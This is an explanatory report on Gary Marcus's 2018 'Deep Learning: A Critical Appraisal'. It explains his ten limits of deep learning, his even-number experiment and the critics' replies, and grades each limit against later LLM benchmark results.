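# Gary Marcus's "Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal" (2018) and its ten limits of deep learning

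## What the paper claimed and why

*Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, then at New York University, lists ten limits of deep learning as it then stood. It concludes that researchers must supplement deep learning with other techniques to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning machines that handle unfamiliar problems as flexibly as people do. Marcus posted the paper on January 2, 2018, and within three days leading researchers were arguing about it publicly.

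Marcus came to artificial intelligence from the study of how children acquire language, and trained at MIT with the psychologist Steven Pinker. Carnegie Council's *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning* (2021) credits Marcus with six books, including *The Algebraic Mind*, about neural networks as models of thought, and *Rebooting AI*, written with Ernest Davis. Marcus also founded the machine-learning company Geometric Intelligence, which Uber bought in 2016.

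### Deep learning in January 2018

Deep learning means training neural networks that have many layers. A network has input units that stand for things such as pixels or words, output units that stand for answers, and layers of hidden units in between. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. To teach a network to read handwritten digits, researchers show it many images with the right labels. An algorithm called back-propagation works out how much each connection contributed to the error in the network's answers, and training adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that error. The trained network maps inputs to outputs and can be applied to images that were not in the training set.

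Deep learning took off in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a network with 60 million weights on roughly a million photographs in about a thousand categories. The network gave the best results yet on ImageNet, the standard test of object recognition. By the end of 2017, deep learning also led in speech recognition and machine translation. DeepMind had built networks that learned Atari games from screen pixels, and had combined other networks with a search program to beat the best human Go players. Marcus grants these successes and attributes them to plentiful data and test cases that closely resemble the training examples.

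Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind today's chatbots, came after the paper. An LLM is a deep-learning network trained first to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. This stage, called pretraining, is the largest, and the network is then usually trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Through in-context learning, LLMs can also pick up a new word, rule or task from a prompt, with no change to the network's connections.

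### The ten limits

In the paper's order, and close to its wording, the limits of deep learning are these:

1. It is data hungry, and works best with thousands, millions or even billions of examples.
2. It is shallow and has limited capacity for transfer, so that a small change to a familiar game can defeat it.
3. It has no natural way to deal with hierarchical structure, such as a clause inside another clause.
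4. It has struggled with open-ended inference, which goes beyond what a text states.
5. It is not sufficiently transparent, since nobody can readily interpret its millions of weights.
6. Its practitioners have not integrated it well with prior knowledge, such as the laws of physics.
7. It cannot inherently distinguish causation from correlation.
8. It presumes a largely stable world, in ways that may be problematic.
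9. It works well as an approximation, but users often cannot fully trust its answers.
10. It is difficult to engineer with, because good performance in one setting guarantees little about the next.

Nine of the ten headings contain the words "thus far"; only the heading on the stable world lacks them. Read strictly, the list describes the field at the start of 2018, so later progress on an item does not show that Marcus was wrong about it. Marcus does imply that the limits will persist, but he argues for that separately, after the list.

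### The argument behind the list

Marcus traces several of the limits (the hunger for data, the vulnerability to fooling, the trouble with inference and transfer) to one fault in how networks generalize. The argument runs as follows:

- Neural networks interpolate, which is to say that they fill in new cases among their training examples. They do not extrapolate to cases beyond them.
- Adding units and layers did not cure this in Marcus's own tests.
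- The networks of 2018 share the fault, because they too learn by back-propagation and depend on their training data.
- Open-ended problems, above all the understanding of language, constantly demand extrapolation.
- General intelligence therefore needs other tools alongside deep learning.

Language is an example of what Marcus means by an open-ended problem. Anyone who hears "John pilked a football to Mary" can tell that "John pilked Mary the football" is also grammatical, although the verb is new. Marcus most wants to add symbolic AI to deep learning, meaning programs that apply explicit rules to symbols and variables, as logic systems and ordinary code do. A rule such as *f = ma* gives an answer for any mass and acceleration, including values no one has tried before. Systems that combine such rules with neural networks are called hybrid, or neurosymbolic.

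The paper relies on recent work by others for its claim that newer networks share the old fault. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni, for instance, had found in 2017 that recurrent networks, the main language networks of the time, coped with small departures from their training but failed when they had to recombine familiar parts systematically. The claim about extrapolation rests on an experiment from 1997.

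### The even-number experiment

Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, gives the full account. The task was to copy a number, *f(x) = x*. The network had ten input units, ten hidden units and ten output units, and each input and output unit stood for one binary digit. When Marcus trained it on all 1,024 possible inputs, it learned the task easily. When Marcus trained it on even numbers only, it copied even numbers, including some that it had never met, and failed on the odd ones. Four digits are enough to show the pattern:

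| Number | Input | Output | Place in the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1100 | 1100 (12) | a training example |
| 14 | 1110 | 1110 (14) | new, but inside the training space |
| 15 | 1111 | 1110 (14) | outside the training space |

"Training space" is Marcus's term for the region around the training examples within which a network can interpolate. The 1998 article gives an exact definition. If each binary digit is a feature with two possible values, a new input lies inside the training space when all of its feature values appeared in training, even if the combination is new, and outside when any of them did not. The network was trained on even numbers, which end in 0 in binary, so any number ending in 1 lay outside its training space.

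The reason for the answer 14 lies in the rule that changes the weights:

change in weight = learning rate × error signal × activation of the sending unit

For an output unit, the error signal is (target − output) × output × (1 − output). Training changes each weight in proportion to the receiving unit's error signal times the sending unit's activation. The last input digit was 0 in every training example, so this product was zero for every connection leaving that digit's unit. Those weights kept their random starting values, and the network learned nothing about how to treat a final 1.

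The target output for the last digit was always 0. If that digit's output unit gives 0.5, the learning rate is 0.1 and the hidden unit feeding it has an activation of 0.8, then the error signal is (0 − 0.5) × 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.125, and the weight changes by 0.1 × −0.125 × 0.8 = −0.01. Every example pushes the weight in the same direction, until the unit gives 0 for any input. The other output units can't correct this, because the equation for one output unit's weights doesn't include the targets or weights of the others. In effect, the network solved a separate problem for each of the ten digits, so learning to copy nine of them did not help it copy the tenth.

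This also explains why making the network larger did not help. Marcus varied the learning rate, the order of the examples and the number of hidden units and layers, and the network still failed on odd numbers. A network trained on sentences of the form "a rose is a rose" likewise failed to complete "a blicket is a", and Marcus argued that training it on 999 such words would not have enabled it to complete the sentence for the thousandth.

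### What the experiment can support

The even numbers in the training data fit the rule "copy the number" and the rule "copy the number but end in 0" equally well. Marcus concedes this, calling the network's response "a perfectly reasonable induction". People answer 15 because they assume that all the digits work alike. The experiment shows that people and one family of networks start with different assumptions, which is a narrower result than showing that the networks can't generalize.

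That difference still mattered for Marcus's purpose, because much of language has the same form as copying. Marcus (2003) describes such functions as universally quantified and one-to-one, meaning that they apply to every instance in their domain and each output belongs to a single input. A new verb, for example, has its own past tense, which no stored answer can supply. Infants appear to have the needed assumption early. In a 1999 study by Marcus and colleagues, seven-month-olds who had heard two minutes of syllables in a pattern such as "la ta ta" recognized the pattern in entirely new syllables. Marcus's group could not reproduce this result in network simulations and attributed the failure to a whole class of networks. *A review of computational models of basic rule learning* (Alhama and Zuidema, 2019) surveys the models that other researchers have since built to explain the infants'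 behaviour.

If the trouble lies in prior assumptions, a designer can change them. Convolution, a standard technique in image recognition, forces a network to treat an object the same way wherever it appears in an image. Marcus accepts that this solves a problem much like the copying task, but only for shifts of position. The 1998 article goes further and describes a network that would copy any number, with one input unit, one output unit and a connection of weight 1. Marcus discounts it as merely symbolic AI built out of units. This makes the thesis hard to test, because if a critic produces a network that extrapolates, a defender could reply that it was manipulating symbols all along. Marcus denied that the argument was circular, pointing out that networks could represent every function in the article and that the failure was in learning them.

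Depending on how one reads the 1998 definition, an LLM's pretraining either achieves extrapolation or only enlarges the training space until little is left outside it. LLMs take in text as fragments from a fixed list, and a very large collection of text contains practically all of them. A made-up word such as "blicket" is then a new combination of familiar fragments. Taken literally, the definition places almost any sentence inside the training space, so the fault Marcus demonstrated hardly arises.

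But Marcus also held that what counts as the training space depends on the function being learned. In another test, the network first learned to copy numbers, both odd and even, and then learned to reverse strings of digits from even numbers alone. It did not extend reversal to odd numbers, although it had already seen numbers ending in 1 in binary. On this view, a rule that first appears in a prompt is a new function, and an LLM that applies it correctly to fresh items has extrapolated. A sceptic can answer that pretraining text contains many examples of people stating a rule and then applying it, so even in-context learning may be interpolation among those examples. Settling this would take tests of LLMs on material that differs from their training text in known ways, not experiments on the network trained on even numbers.

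In *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus (2020) tested GPT-2, an LLM that OpenAI had released in 2019. The model was told that six frogs sat on a log, two left and three joined, and it answered that there were seventeen frogs. Marcus concluded that larger data sets had some value but that the field needed a more fundamental rethink. GPT-2's errors showed that broad pretraining could leave simple reasoning unreliable. However, they are weak evidence about models trained on far more text, and the ten limits in the 2018 paper have to be judged on those models.

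### Two passages that bear on language models

A footnote in Marcus's opening description of deep learning restricts the paper to classification (sorting inputs into categories) and excludes other uses, including generative models that create images and networks that learn probability distributions. LLMs generate text using a learned probability distribution over what comes next, so the footnote, read literally, exempts them from the ten limits, though the list itself discusses networks that model language. The footnote is a weaker reason to exempt LLMs from the paper's conclusion, which is about what deep learning as a whole can contribute to general intelligence.

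In Section 5.1, Marcus comes much closer to a prediction about LLMs. He discusses unsupervised learning, in which a network learns without human labels, and describes a proposal by Yann LeCun, then Facebook's director of AI research, to train a network to predict the next frame of a video. The video itself would supply the correct answers. Marcus called the approach useful but saw "no advance there towards open-ended inference, interpretability or debuggability". In his view, the result would still be a data-hungry system without explicit variables. LLM pretraining applies the same principle to text, so the progress of LLMs in open-ended inference is a fair test of Marcus's judgment, whereas progress on the limits he qualified with "thus far" is not.

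### The replies

Thomas Dietterich, a prominent machine-learning researcher, called the paper disappointing in a series of tweets. His first complaint, reprinted by The Next Web (2018), was that Marcus barely addressed achievements such as translation and played down ImageNet. Synced's *Gary Marcus' Deep Learning Critique Triggers Backlash* (2018) reports his more technical objection that deep learning learns representations as well as mappings. Dietterich wrote that a translation network reads a sentence, represents it in memory and generates another, and does so better than symbolic AI ever did.

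Marcus had already acknowledged in the paper that networks form their own intermediate representations, so the two sides disagreed less on that point than the tone suggests. Dietterich's translation example is a stronger objection to the view of deep learning as a way of sorting inputs into categories. A translation network picks each word from a fixed vocabulary, which is a kind of classification, but by doing this repeatedly it produces sentences that nobody has written before.

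LeCun endorsed Dietterich's reply and, according to Synced, suggested that Marcus had confused deep learning with supervised learning, which relies on labelled examples. The paper's text doesn't support this charge, since section 5.1 states that deep learning can do without labels. The charge is more reasonable as a criticism of the paper's evidence, because most of it came from supervised networks and game-playing systems, while the most important advance for language came from learning without labels.

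Marcus defended the paper in the essay "In Defense of Skepticism About Deep Learning". That December, after another dispute with the same two critics, he returned to the subject in Nautilus with *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (2018), which described deep learning as a terrific tool for perceptual classification that its advocates had oversold. He also conceded to Dietterich that nobody had formally proved that deep learning has limits. His case rested on observed failures in reasoning, language comprehension and resistance to deceptive inputs, and such evidence can weaken as systems improve.

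In the 2019 Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Gary Marcus*, the interviewer asked which of the ten challenges would have the biggest impact if solved. Marcus admitted to being evasive and named none, because the ten "go together a lot". He said a good solution would start from what he called cognitive models, such as knowing that the thread on a bottle cap fits the thread on the bottle, and that several of the other problems would then become easier. His answer emphasized common sense, whereas the paper had treated extrapolation as the most important reason to seek new methods.

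### Grading the limits

Marcus's headings describe deep learning in 2018, so this report compares the failures he listed with what systems do at the end of 2026. It grades a limit as overcome if current systems pass the paper's own examples and harder tests of the same fault, reduced if they pass many such tests but the fault is still measurable, and standing if the fault is much as it was in 2018. Each grade must also state whether the network succeeds alone or with outside tools, such as a program that does its arithmetic or checks its proofs. A network that passes only by running ordinary code has solved the user's problem, but as part of a hybrid system, which is what Marcus recommended.

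## Limits on learning and reasoning

Limits 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 concern what a network learns in training and how far that learning generalizes to new material.

### Data hunger

Marcus criticized deep learning both for the number of examples it needed and for lacking any mechanism for learning a concept from a verbal definition. He illustrated the second problem with "schmister", a word he invented for a sister over 10 but under 21. Anyone who hears the definition once can say whether a friend has a schmister.

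LLMs do this through in-context learning. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, Brown and colleagues gave the model one-line definitions of invented words, and it used the words in sensible sentences. In 2022, Eisenschlos and colleagues tested whether LLMs could also reason with such words. Their test, WinoDict, replaces the deciding word in short reasoning puzzles with an invented word and its definition. The LLMs of the time did far worse on it than on the original puzzles.

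In the first two versions of ARC-AGI, a series of tests devised by the researcher François Chollet, the solver must infer a rule from examples, not just apply a definition. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and a new grid to which the solver must apply the same rule. AI models can now often do this with only a handful of examples. In November 2026 ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

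Before it is given any prompt, a language model is trained on far more text than a person encounters in childhood. According to *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026), Meta trained Llama 3 (2024) on about 15 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), while a 13-year-old may have encountered about 100 million words. If a token is three-quarters of a word, Llama 3's training data contained roughly 110,000 times as many words. Alibaba reported 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3 in 2025, more than twice as many as for Llama 3. The makers of the strongest models rarely publish this figure.

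The comparison is not like for like, since an LLM learns chemistry, law and dozens of languages, and a child can see and touch things. BabyLM, an annual research challenge, removes part of the mismatch. As Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, explain, entrants to its two standard tracks train language models on less than 100 million or 10 million words. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) describes an entry at the larger size that learns during training how to split words into fragments. Its better model, SubSegDeBERTa, compares with the organisers' GPT-2 baseline as follows:

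| Test | What the model must do | Chance | GPT-2 | SubSegDeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | prefer the grammatical sentence of a pair | 50 | 74.73 | 78.22 |
| COMPS | infer that a made-up kind of thing has the properties of its category | 50 | 55.85 | 57.77 |
| EWoK | match everyday situations with what fits them | 50 | 54.37 | 55.39 |
| Entity tracking | follow the contents of boxes as items move | 20 | 16.91 | 22.28 |

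These networks learn a good deal of grammar but very little else when trained on as much language as a child hears. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) finds that such models generally fall short of people even on grammar. It adds that the comparison favors the models, because most of them are trained on the data three to ten times, while a child hears it once.

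The COMPS score matters most here because that test is close to the schmister problem. In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) concluded that 100 million words are too few for robust in-context learning. They cite earlier work in which the internal circuits needed for in-context learning appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. An LLM can learn "schmister" from one sentence because it has already been trained on far more words than any child hears.

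Better methods may somewhat reduce the amount of training data needed. The most effective BabyLM entries of 2025 changed the network's design or its training objective, and in 2026 a network with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. Limit 1 is reduced, because LLMs handle the paper's example without outside tools, but training them takes more data than it did in 2018.

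### Shallow transfer

Marcus pointed out that "deep" refers to a network's layers and not to its grasp of concepts. His main example is the Atari game Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. A widely shared video credited DeepMind's network with realizing that the best tactic was to dig a tunnel through the bricks. Researchers at the company Vicarious tested A3C, a later DeepMind method, on slightly altered versions of the game. A3C failed when they moved the paddle to a different height or put a wall in the middle of the screen, and Marcus concluded that the system had never learned what a wall or a paddle was.

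Marcus found the same weakness in reading. In the SQuAD test, networks answer a question by picking out words from a passage. Robin Jia and Percy Liang added one irrelevant sentence to each passage. For instance, they gave a paragraph about the quarterback John Elway's Super Bowl an invented sentence about a quarterback called Jeff Dean in a "Champ Bowl". The mean accuracy of sixteen models fell from 75% to 36%.

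Irrelevant text could still mislead the reasoning models of 2025, which are LLMs trained to write out their reasoning at length before they answer. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev and colleagues (2025) added a remark to the end of mathematics problems that cats sleep for most of their lives, which more than doubled the chance of a wrong answer. The models still solved most problems, so the effect was much smaller than in Jia and Liang's experiment.

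An Apple study from June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*, seemed to show a deeper failure. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues gave reasoning models increasingly hard versions of four puzzles. One was the Tower of Hanoi, where the solver moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini solved small versions but failed completely beyond a certain size. Near that point they wrote shorter reasoning, although they had room for more, and including the solution method in the prompt did not help.

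Alex Lawsen replied the same month, in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, that the design of the tests explained much of the collapse. Some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles had no solution. The Tower of Hanoi test required the models to print every move, but when Lawsen asked for a short program to print them, several models succeeded with 15 disks. Small errors also compound. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, its chance of a flawless solution falls from 77% with 8 disks (255 moves) to 36% with 10 (1,023 moves) and under 2% with 12 (4,095 moves).

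This doesn't account for everything Apple found. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran the tests and reported that models could solve very large river crossings when the puzzles were solvable. But the models still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at about eight disks, even when the researchers let them work in stages. Later that year, in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues got a small OpenAI model to solve the 20-disk puzzle, which took 1,048,575 moves. An ordinary program asked the model for one move at a time and took a vote among repeated answers. The model could do each step but needed outside code to keep a million of them in order, so this was a success for a hybrid system.

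ARC-AGI-3, a test given to the models of 2026, is closer to the altered Breakout game. It puts a system into turn-based games that it has never seen, with no stated rules or goal. When the test launched in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%, according to The Decoder. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the scoring compares the number of actions a system needs on each level with a human baseline, so a system that finishes a level inefficiently scores low. By September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra had used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The model also wrote down how unfamiliar games worked as logical rules in its own shorthand, which the Breakout network did not do.

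The scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. A provider adapter also preserves its earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the standard results for the newest models:

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, best listed score | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness |
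|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 100% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 91.3% | 97.5% | 49.8% |

An adapter supplies memory but does not work out any moves, so it is a weaker form of help than a calculator or a proof checker. People also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. A larger reservation is that the skill is recent and only the strongest models have it. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model released in October, scored 61.3% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.82% on ARC-AGI-3.

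Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the system impressive, asked how robust its ability was and predicted trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world. One of the four challenges he proposed for future systems in the 2018 paper was a stricter test, general game playing in which learning one first-person shooter improves play on another. ARC-AGI-3 requires a system to apply general knowledge to each new game but does not measure whether one game makes the next easier. Limit 2 is reduced, since the best models, given a memory, adapt to games far stranger than a Breakout screen with a raised paddle. However, irrelevant sentences and long chains of steps have caused measurable failures in models much newer than those Marcus discussed.

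### Hierarchical structure

Sentences can contain clauses nested inside other clauses. Marcus's example begins "the teenager who previously crossed the Atlantic set a record". The clause "who previously crossed the Atlantic" identifies the teenager, and a reader has to connect "set" with "teenager" even though "the Atlantic" is closer. Marcus argued that most language networks treated a sentence as a flat sequence of words and so had to rely on inadequate substitutes for structure, such as a word's position.

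Marcus's evidence came from Lake and Baroni, who had trained recurrent networks to turn commands into actions, so that "walk twice" becomes WALK WALK. When they held out commands at random, the best network got more than 99% of them right. They then trained networks on "jump" only as a single word, alongside many combinations of the other verbs, and tested them on "jump twice" and similar commands. Accuracy was about 1%. On commands that needed longer action sequences than any in training, the best network got about 21% right.

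Later networks solved both problems, with different methods. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Zhou and colleagues gave an OpenAI model 14 worked examples and had it break each command into shorter ones. The model got at least 99% of the long commands right, compared with 16% with ordinary step-by-step prompting, although a small script wrote out the repeated actions at the end. In a 2023 *Nature* paper, Lake and Baroni trained a standard transformer, the type of network behind LLMs, on a stream of small artificial tasks in which the meanings of words kept changing. It then handled new combinations such as "jump twice" almost perfectly, but still failed when the output had to be longer than in training.

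LLMs can also describe sentence structure as a linguist would. In *Large Linguistic Models* (2025), Beguš, Dąbkowski and Rhodes asked several LLMs to draw tree diagrams of sentences such as "The astronomy the ancients we revere studied was not separate from astrology", which has a clause within a clause within a clause. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, did this far better than the others. Writing computer-checked mathematical proofs, as AI systems did in 2026, is a stricter test, because the checker rejects a proof if a single step is nested wrongly.

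None of this means that the networks represent hierarchy explicitly, as symbolic AI does when it stores a sentence as a tree that a programmer can inspect. But the structure is not wholly absent. In 2019 John Hewitt and Christopher Manning studied BERT, an early transformer that turns each word into a list of numbers, or vector. They found a single matrix *B* for which

‖*B*(*hᵢ* − *hⱼ*)‖² ≈ the number of steps between words *i* and *j* in the sentence's tree

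where *hᵢ* and *hⱼ* are the two words' vectors. Distances inside the network thus roughly mirror distances in a tree that nobody had built into it. The result does not establish that BERT uses this information, but it does count against Marcus's description of what networks learn as flat.

His phrase "no natural way" is better supported. In a study that Bazin and colleagues review, Yedetore and colleagues (2023) trained networks on speech recorded around children and tested how they form questions. English speakers turn "the boy who can swim is tall" into "is the boy who can swim tall?" by moving the verb of the main clause. The networks leaned towards the wrong rule, which is to move the first verb like "is" or "can" in the sentence. Networks apparently need much more data, or training designed for the purpose, to learn a preference for hierarchy.

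Limit 3 no longer shows in how models behave. Current LLMs handle the paper's examples of nested clauses, and much harder structures, in ordinary language without any outside tool, although they have no explicit trees to represent that structure.

### Open-ended inference and prior knowledge

Marcus illustrated limits 4 and 6 with questions that people can answer without having studied the subject, such as whether pushing a pin into a carrot leaves a hole in the carrot or in the pin, and whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt. As far as he knew, nobody had tried such questions with deep learning. Under limit 4, he argued that networks could find an answer stated in a text but could not draw the endless inferences that a text merely suggests. Under limit 6, he argued that researchers trained each network on a self-contained set of data and deliberately excluded other knowledge.

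Pretraining lets networks learn everyday knowledge without anyone having to write it down as explicit facts. A network predicting the next word in a story about sticking a pin into a carrot does better if it has learned that the hole ends up in the carrot. The BabyLM scores suggest that this takes more than 100 million words of text, since models trained on that much scored close to chance on everyday knowledge. LLMs trained on trillions of words answer Marcus's questions easily, but that alone proves little, because he and Ernest Davis published the questions in 2015 and the answers may be in the training text.

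The Winograd Schema Challenge is better evidence. It tests whether a system can tell what a pronoun refers to when only common sense can decide, as in "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big". In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2023), Kocijan, Davis, Marcus and colleagues acknowledged that systems built on pretrained networks had passed 90% accuracy by 2019, but they did not accept that this settled the question of common sense.

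An AI system met another of the 2018 paper's four challenges, school science, at about the same time. The best entry in the Allen Institute's contest on eighth-grade questions had scored 59% in 2016. In 2019 the institute's Aristo system, which combined language models with other solvers, correctly answered more than 90% of the multiple-choice questions without diagrams on New York's eighth-grade science exam.

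A third challenge was to watch any video, or read any text, and answer open questions about motives and what would happen next. At the end of 2024, Marcus included versions of this challenge for new films and novels in a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. In September 2026 Marcus wrote that, to his knowledge, no AI had succeeded at any of the bet's ten tasks. However, he has a stake in the outcome, and the film task also forbids inventing events, so it tests reliability as well as understanding. Limit 4 is reduced, because LLMs now draw most everyday inferences on their own, but their understanding of long, unfamiliar stories remains in dispute.

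Limit 6 also raises an engineering problem, which is how to give a network a rule that people already know. Marcus's example was a network that learned from images whether towers of blocks would fall, with none of Newton's laws built in. Researchers had in fact begun to build such laws into training. Raissi, Perdikaris and Karniadakis proposed physics-informed neural networks in 2017, which minimize

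total error = error on the data + violation of the known equation

This works when the rule is an equation, and it makes the network more likely to follow the rule but does not guarantee that it will. It helps little with a statement such as "all men are mortal".

With an LLM, anyone can put a rule of that kind in the prompt, and the model will usually apply it. Training the rule into the weights is less dependable. Berglund and colleagues, in *The Reversal Curse* (2023), trained models on invented facts, including that Uriah Hawthorne composed "Abyssal Melodies". The models could not answer who had composed it, although LLMs make this inference easily when the fact is in the prompt. In 2025, Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared prompting with further training, using the same invented information for both. Models generally made reversals and simple deductions more flexibly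 when the information was in the prompt. The gap narrowed when the researchers had the model work out the consequences first and added them to the training data. A programmer who adds a rule to symbolic AI does not have to list its consequences.

The last of the four challenges, a robot that builds tents or shelves from instructions, requires a system to apply stated knowledge to physical objects. Tie and colleagues reported progress in *Manual2Skill* (2025). Their system used a vision-language model, an LLM that also takes in images, to turn the pictures in a furniture manual into a plan. A second network estimated how the parts fitted together, and a motion planner moved the robot, which assembled several real IKEA items. This hybrid system worked on only a few products, whereas Marcus had arbitrary furniture in mind. Limit 6 is less severe than it was, because pretraining supplies broad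 knowledge and a prompt can supply a rule, but nobody can yet write a rule into a trained network and count on it to follow everything the rule implies.

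## Limits on relying on the results

Limits 7, 8, 5, 9 and 10 concern how far people can rely on a network's answers once its training is over.

### Causation

Marcus objected that deep learning picks up correlations "with no inherent representation of causality". For example, children's height and vocabulary rise together because both increase with age, not because growing taller teaches them words. A network can easily learn this correlation, but it has more trouble representing the reason for it.

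Probabilities make the difference exact. Suppose that half the children in a group are 6 years old and half are 12. Of the younger ones, 20% are tall and 10% have a large vocabulary. Of the older ones, 80% are tall and 90% have a large vocabulary. Within each age group, height makes no difference to vocabulary. Then

P(large vocabulary | tall) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

P(large vocabulary | *do*(tall)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50

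0.74 is the share among children who happen to be tall, four-fifths of whom are 12. The term *do* is the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for an intervention, which here means making every child tall without changing their ages. The share would be 0.50 whether every child were made tall or short, so height has no effect on vocabulary.

LLMs can repeat that smoking causes cancer without any causal reasoning, because the claim appears in their training text. *Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) measured how much models depend on such facts by replacing names like "smoking" and "cancer" with X₁ and X₂ in questions that included the relevant probabilities. On yes-or-no questions about interventions, the accuracy of five small models fell from 61.8% to 54.2%, close to guessing. Nine larger models lost 6.7 points on average. However, none of these models was among the strongest systems, and the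 larger ones had to answer immediately, without reasoning first.

Newer models do well when a text supplies the causes. In *METER*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) used passages about causes and effects that LLMs did not connect without the passage. Given five options, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 93.5% of questions about what caused an event, but at most 77.5% of questions about what would have happened otherwise. People make such mistakes too. On another causal reasoning test, in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), 142 people averaged 71% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%.

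Finding a cause by experiment is much harder for AI models. Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *ACED*, gave models a simulated production system, such as a greenhouse, whose output had dropped. The models had 15 experiments to find the cause among about 25 controls and recommend a fix. The researchers assigned the controls' effects at random, so textbook knowledge was little help. GPT-6 Astra, the best model, found a working fix in 53% of cases and also explained the fault correctly in 43%. A simple program that ranked the controls by their correlation with the output and then tested them found a fix in about 51%. When there were two separate causes, no model succeeded more than 6% of the time.

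Part of the difficulty was record-keeping, since GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 41% in its first run to 56% when it could see its full history and not just its own notes. Another large part was deciding what to test. When Chen and colleagues told the models which causal question to answer, nine of 17 got at least 96% right.

There is a theoretical reason to expect capable systems to represent causes. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that acts in an environment, where *P* is the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. A table of these probabilities is a causal model, because it gives the results of acting. Suppose the agent can pursue any goal made of up to *n* sub-goals, and its chance of success is never less than (1 − δ) times the best possible. Then anyone who can query the agent can work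 out an estimate *P̂* whose error is limited:

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))]

If *P* is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 for goals with 51 sub-goals and 0.05 for goals with 201. The method is to give the agent a choice between two goals and see which it pursues, since that shows which it is more likely to achieve. An agent that seeks only immediate results need not contain such a model.

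The proof assumes that the agent sees the whole environment and that the environment's rules never change. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the proof to partly hidden environments. Neither result shows that any particular LLM is competent enough for the theorem to apply.

Prediction alone does not require a model of this kind. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on simulated orbits until it could accurately predict the paths of planets in solar systems it had never seen. They then trained it further on a small set of examples to give the gravitational force on each planet. By Newton's law that force is

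*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. The network's forces fitted no such law, and the formula that best described them changed from one sample of solar systems to another. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) attributes what such networks learn to the assumptions built into them, which is also the best explanation of Marcus's even-number experiment. The orbit result does not contradict the theorem, because this network only predicted positions and never had to act to reach a goal.

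Limit 7 is reduced. LLMs can state causes and reason about them without outside tools, but even the best still fail more than half of the investigations in a demanding test.

### A stable world

Marcus expected deep learning to work best where the rules never change, as in Go, and less well in politics and economics. He warned that stock-prediction systems would probably meet the fate of Google Flu Trends, a service that Google launched in 2008 to estimate the spread of flu from people's searches. Ginsberg and colleagues described its method in *Nature* in 2009. It used the equation

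logit(*P*) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(*Q*)

where *P* is the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, *Q* is the share of searches that concern flu, and logit(*x*) means ln(*x* / (1 − *x*)). Google set β₀ and β₁ to fit past flu seasons.

In *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014), Lazer and colleagues reported that Flu Trends' estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. In early 2013 it estimated more than twice the true share of visits. They partly blamed changes to Google's search engine, such as suggesting related searches, which could increase searches about flu even if flu itself had not increased. Flu Trends was still using the same equation, although the meaning of *Q* had changed. Flu Trends was not a deep-learning system, so its failure illustrates a risk of statistical prediction in general.

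Weather is a different case, because the laws of physics stay the same as conditions change, so a network trained on past storms can be useful for new ones. According to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026), Google DeepMind's model makes three-day forecasts that are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones. The meteorologist Michael Lowry reported in September that the model had so far predicted that season's storm paths better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by up to 30% at five days.

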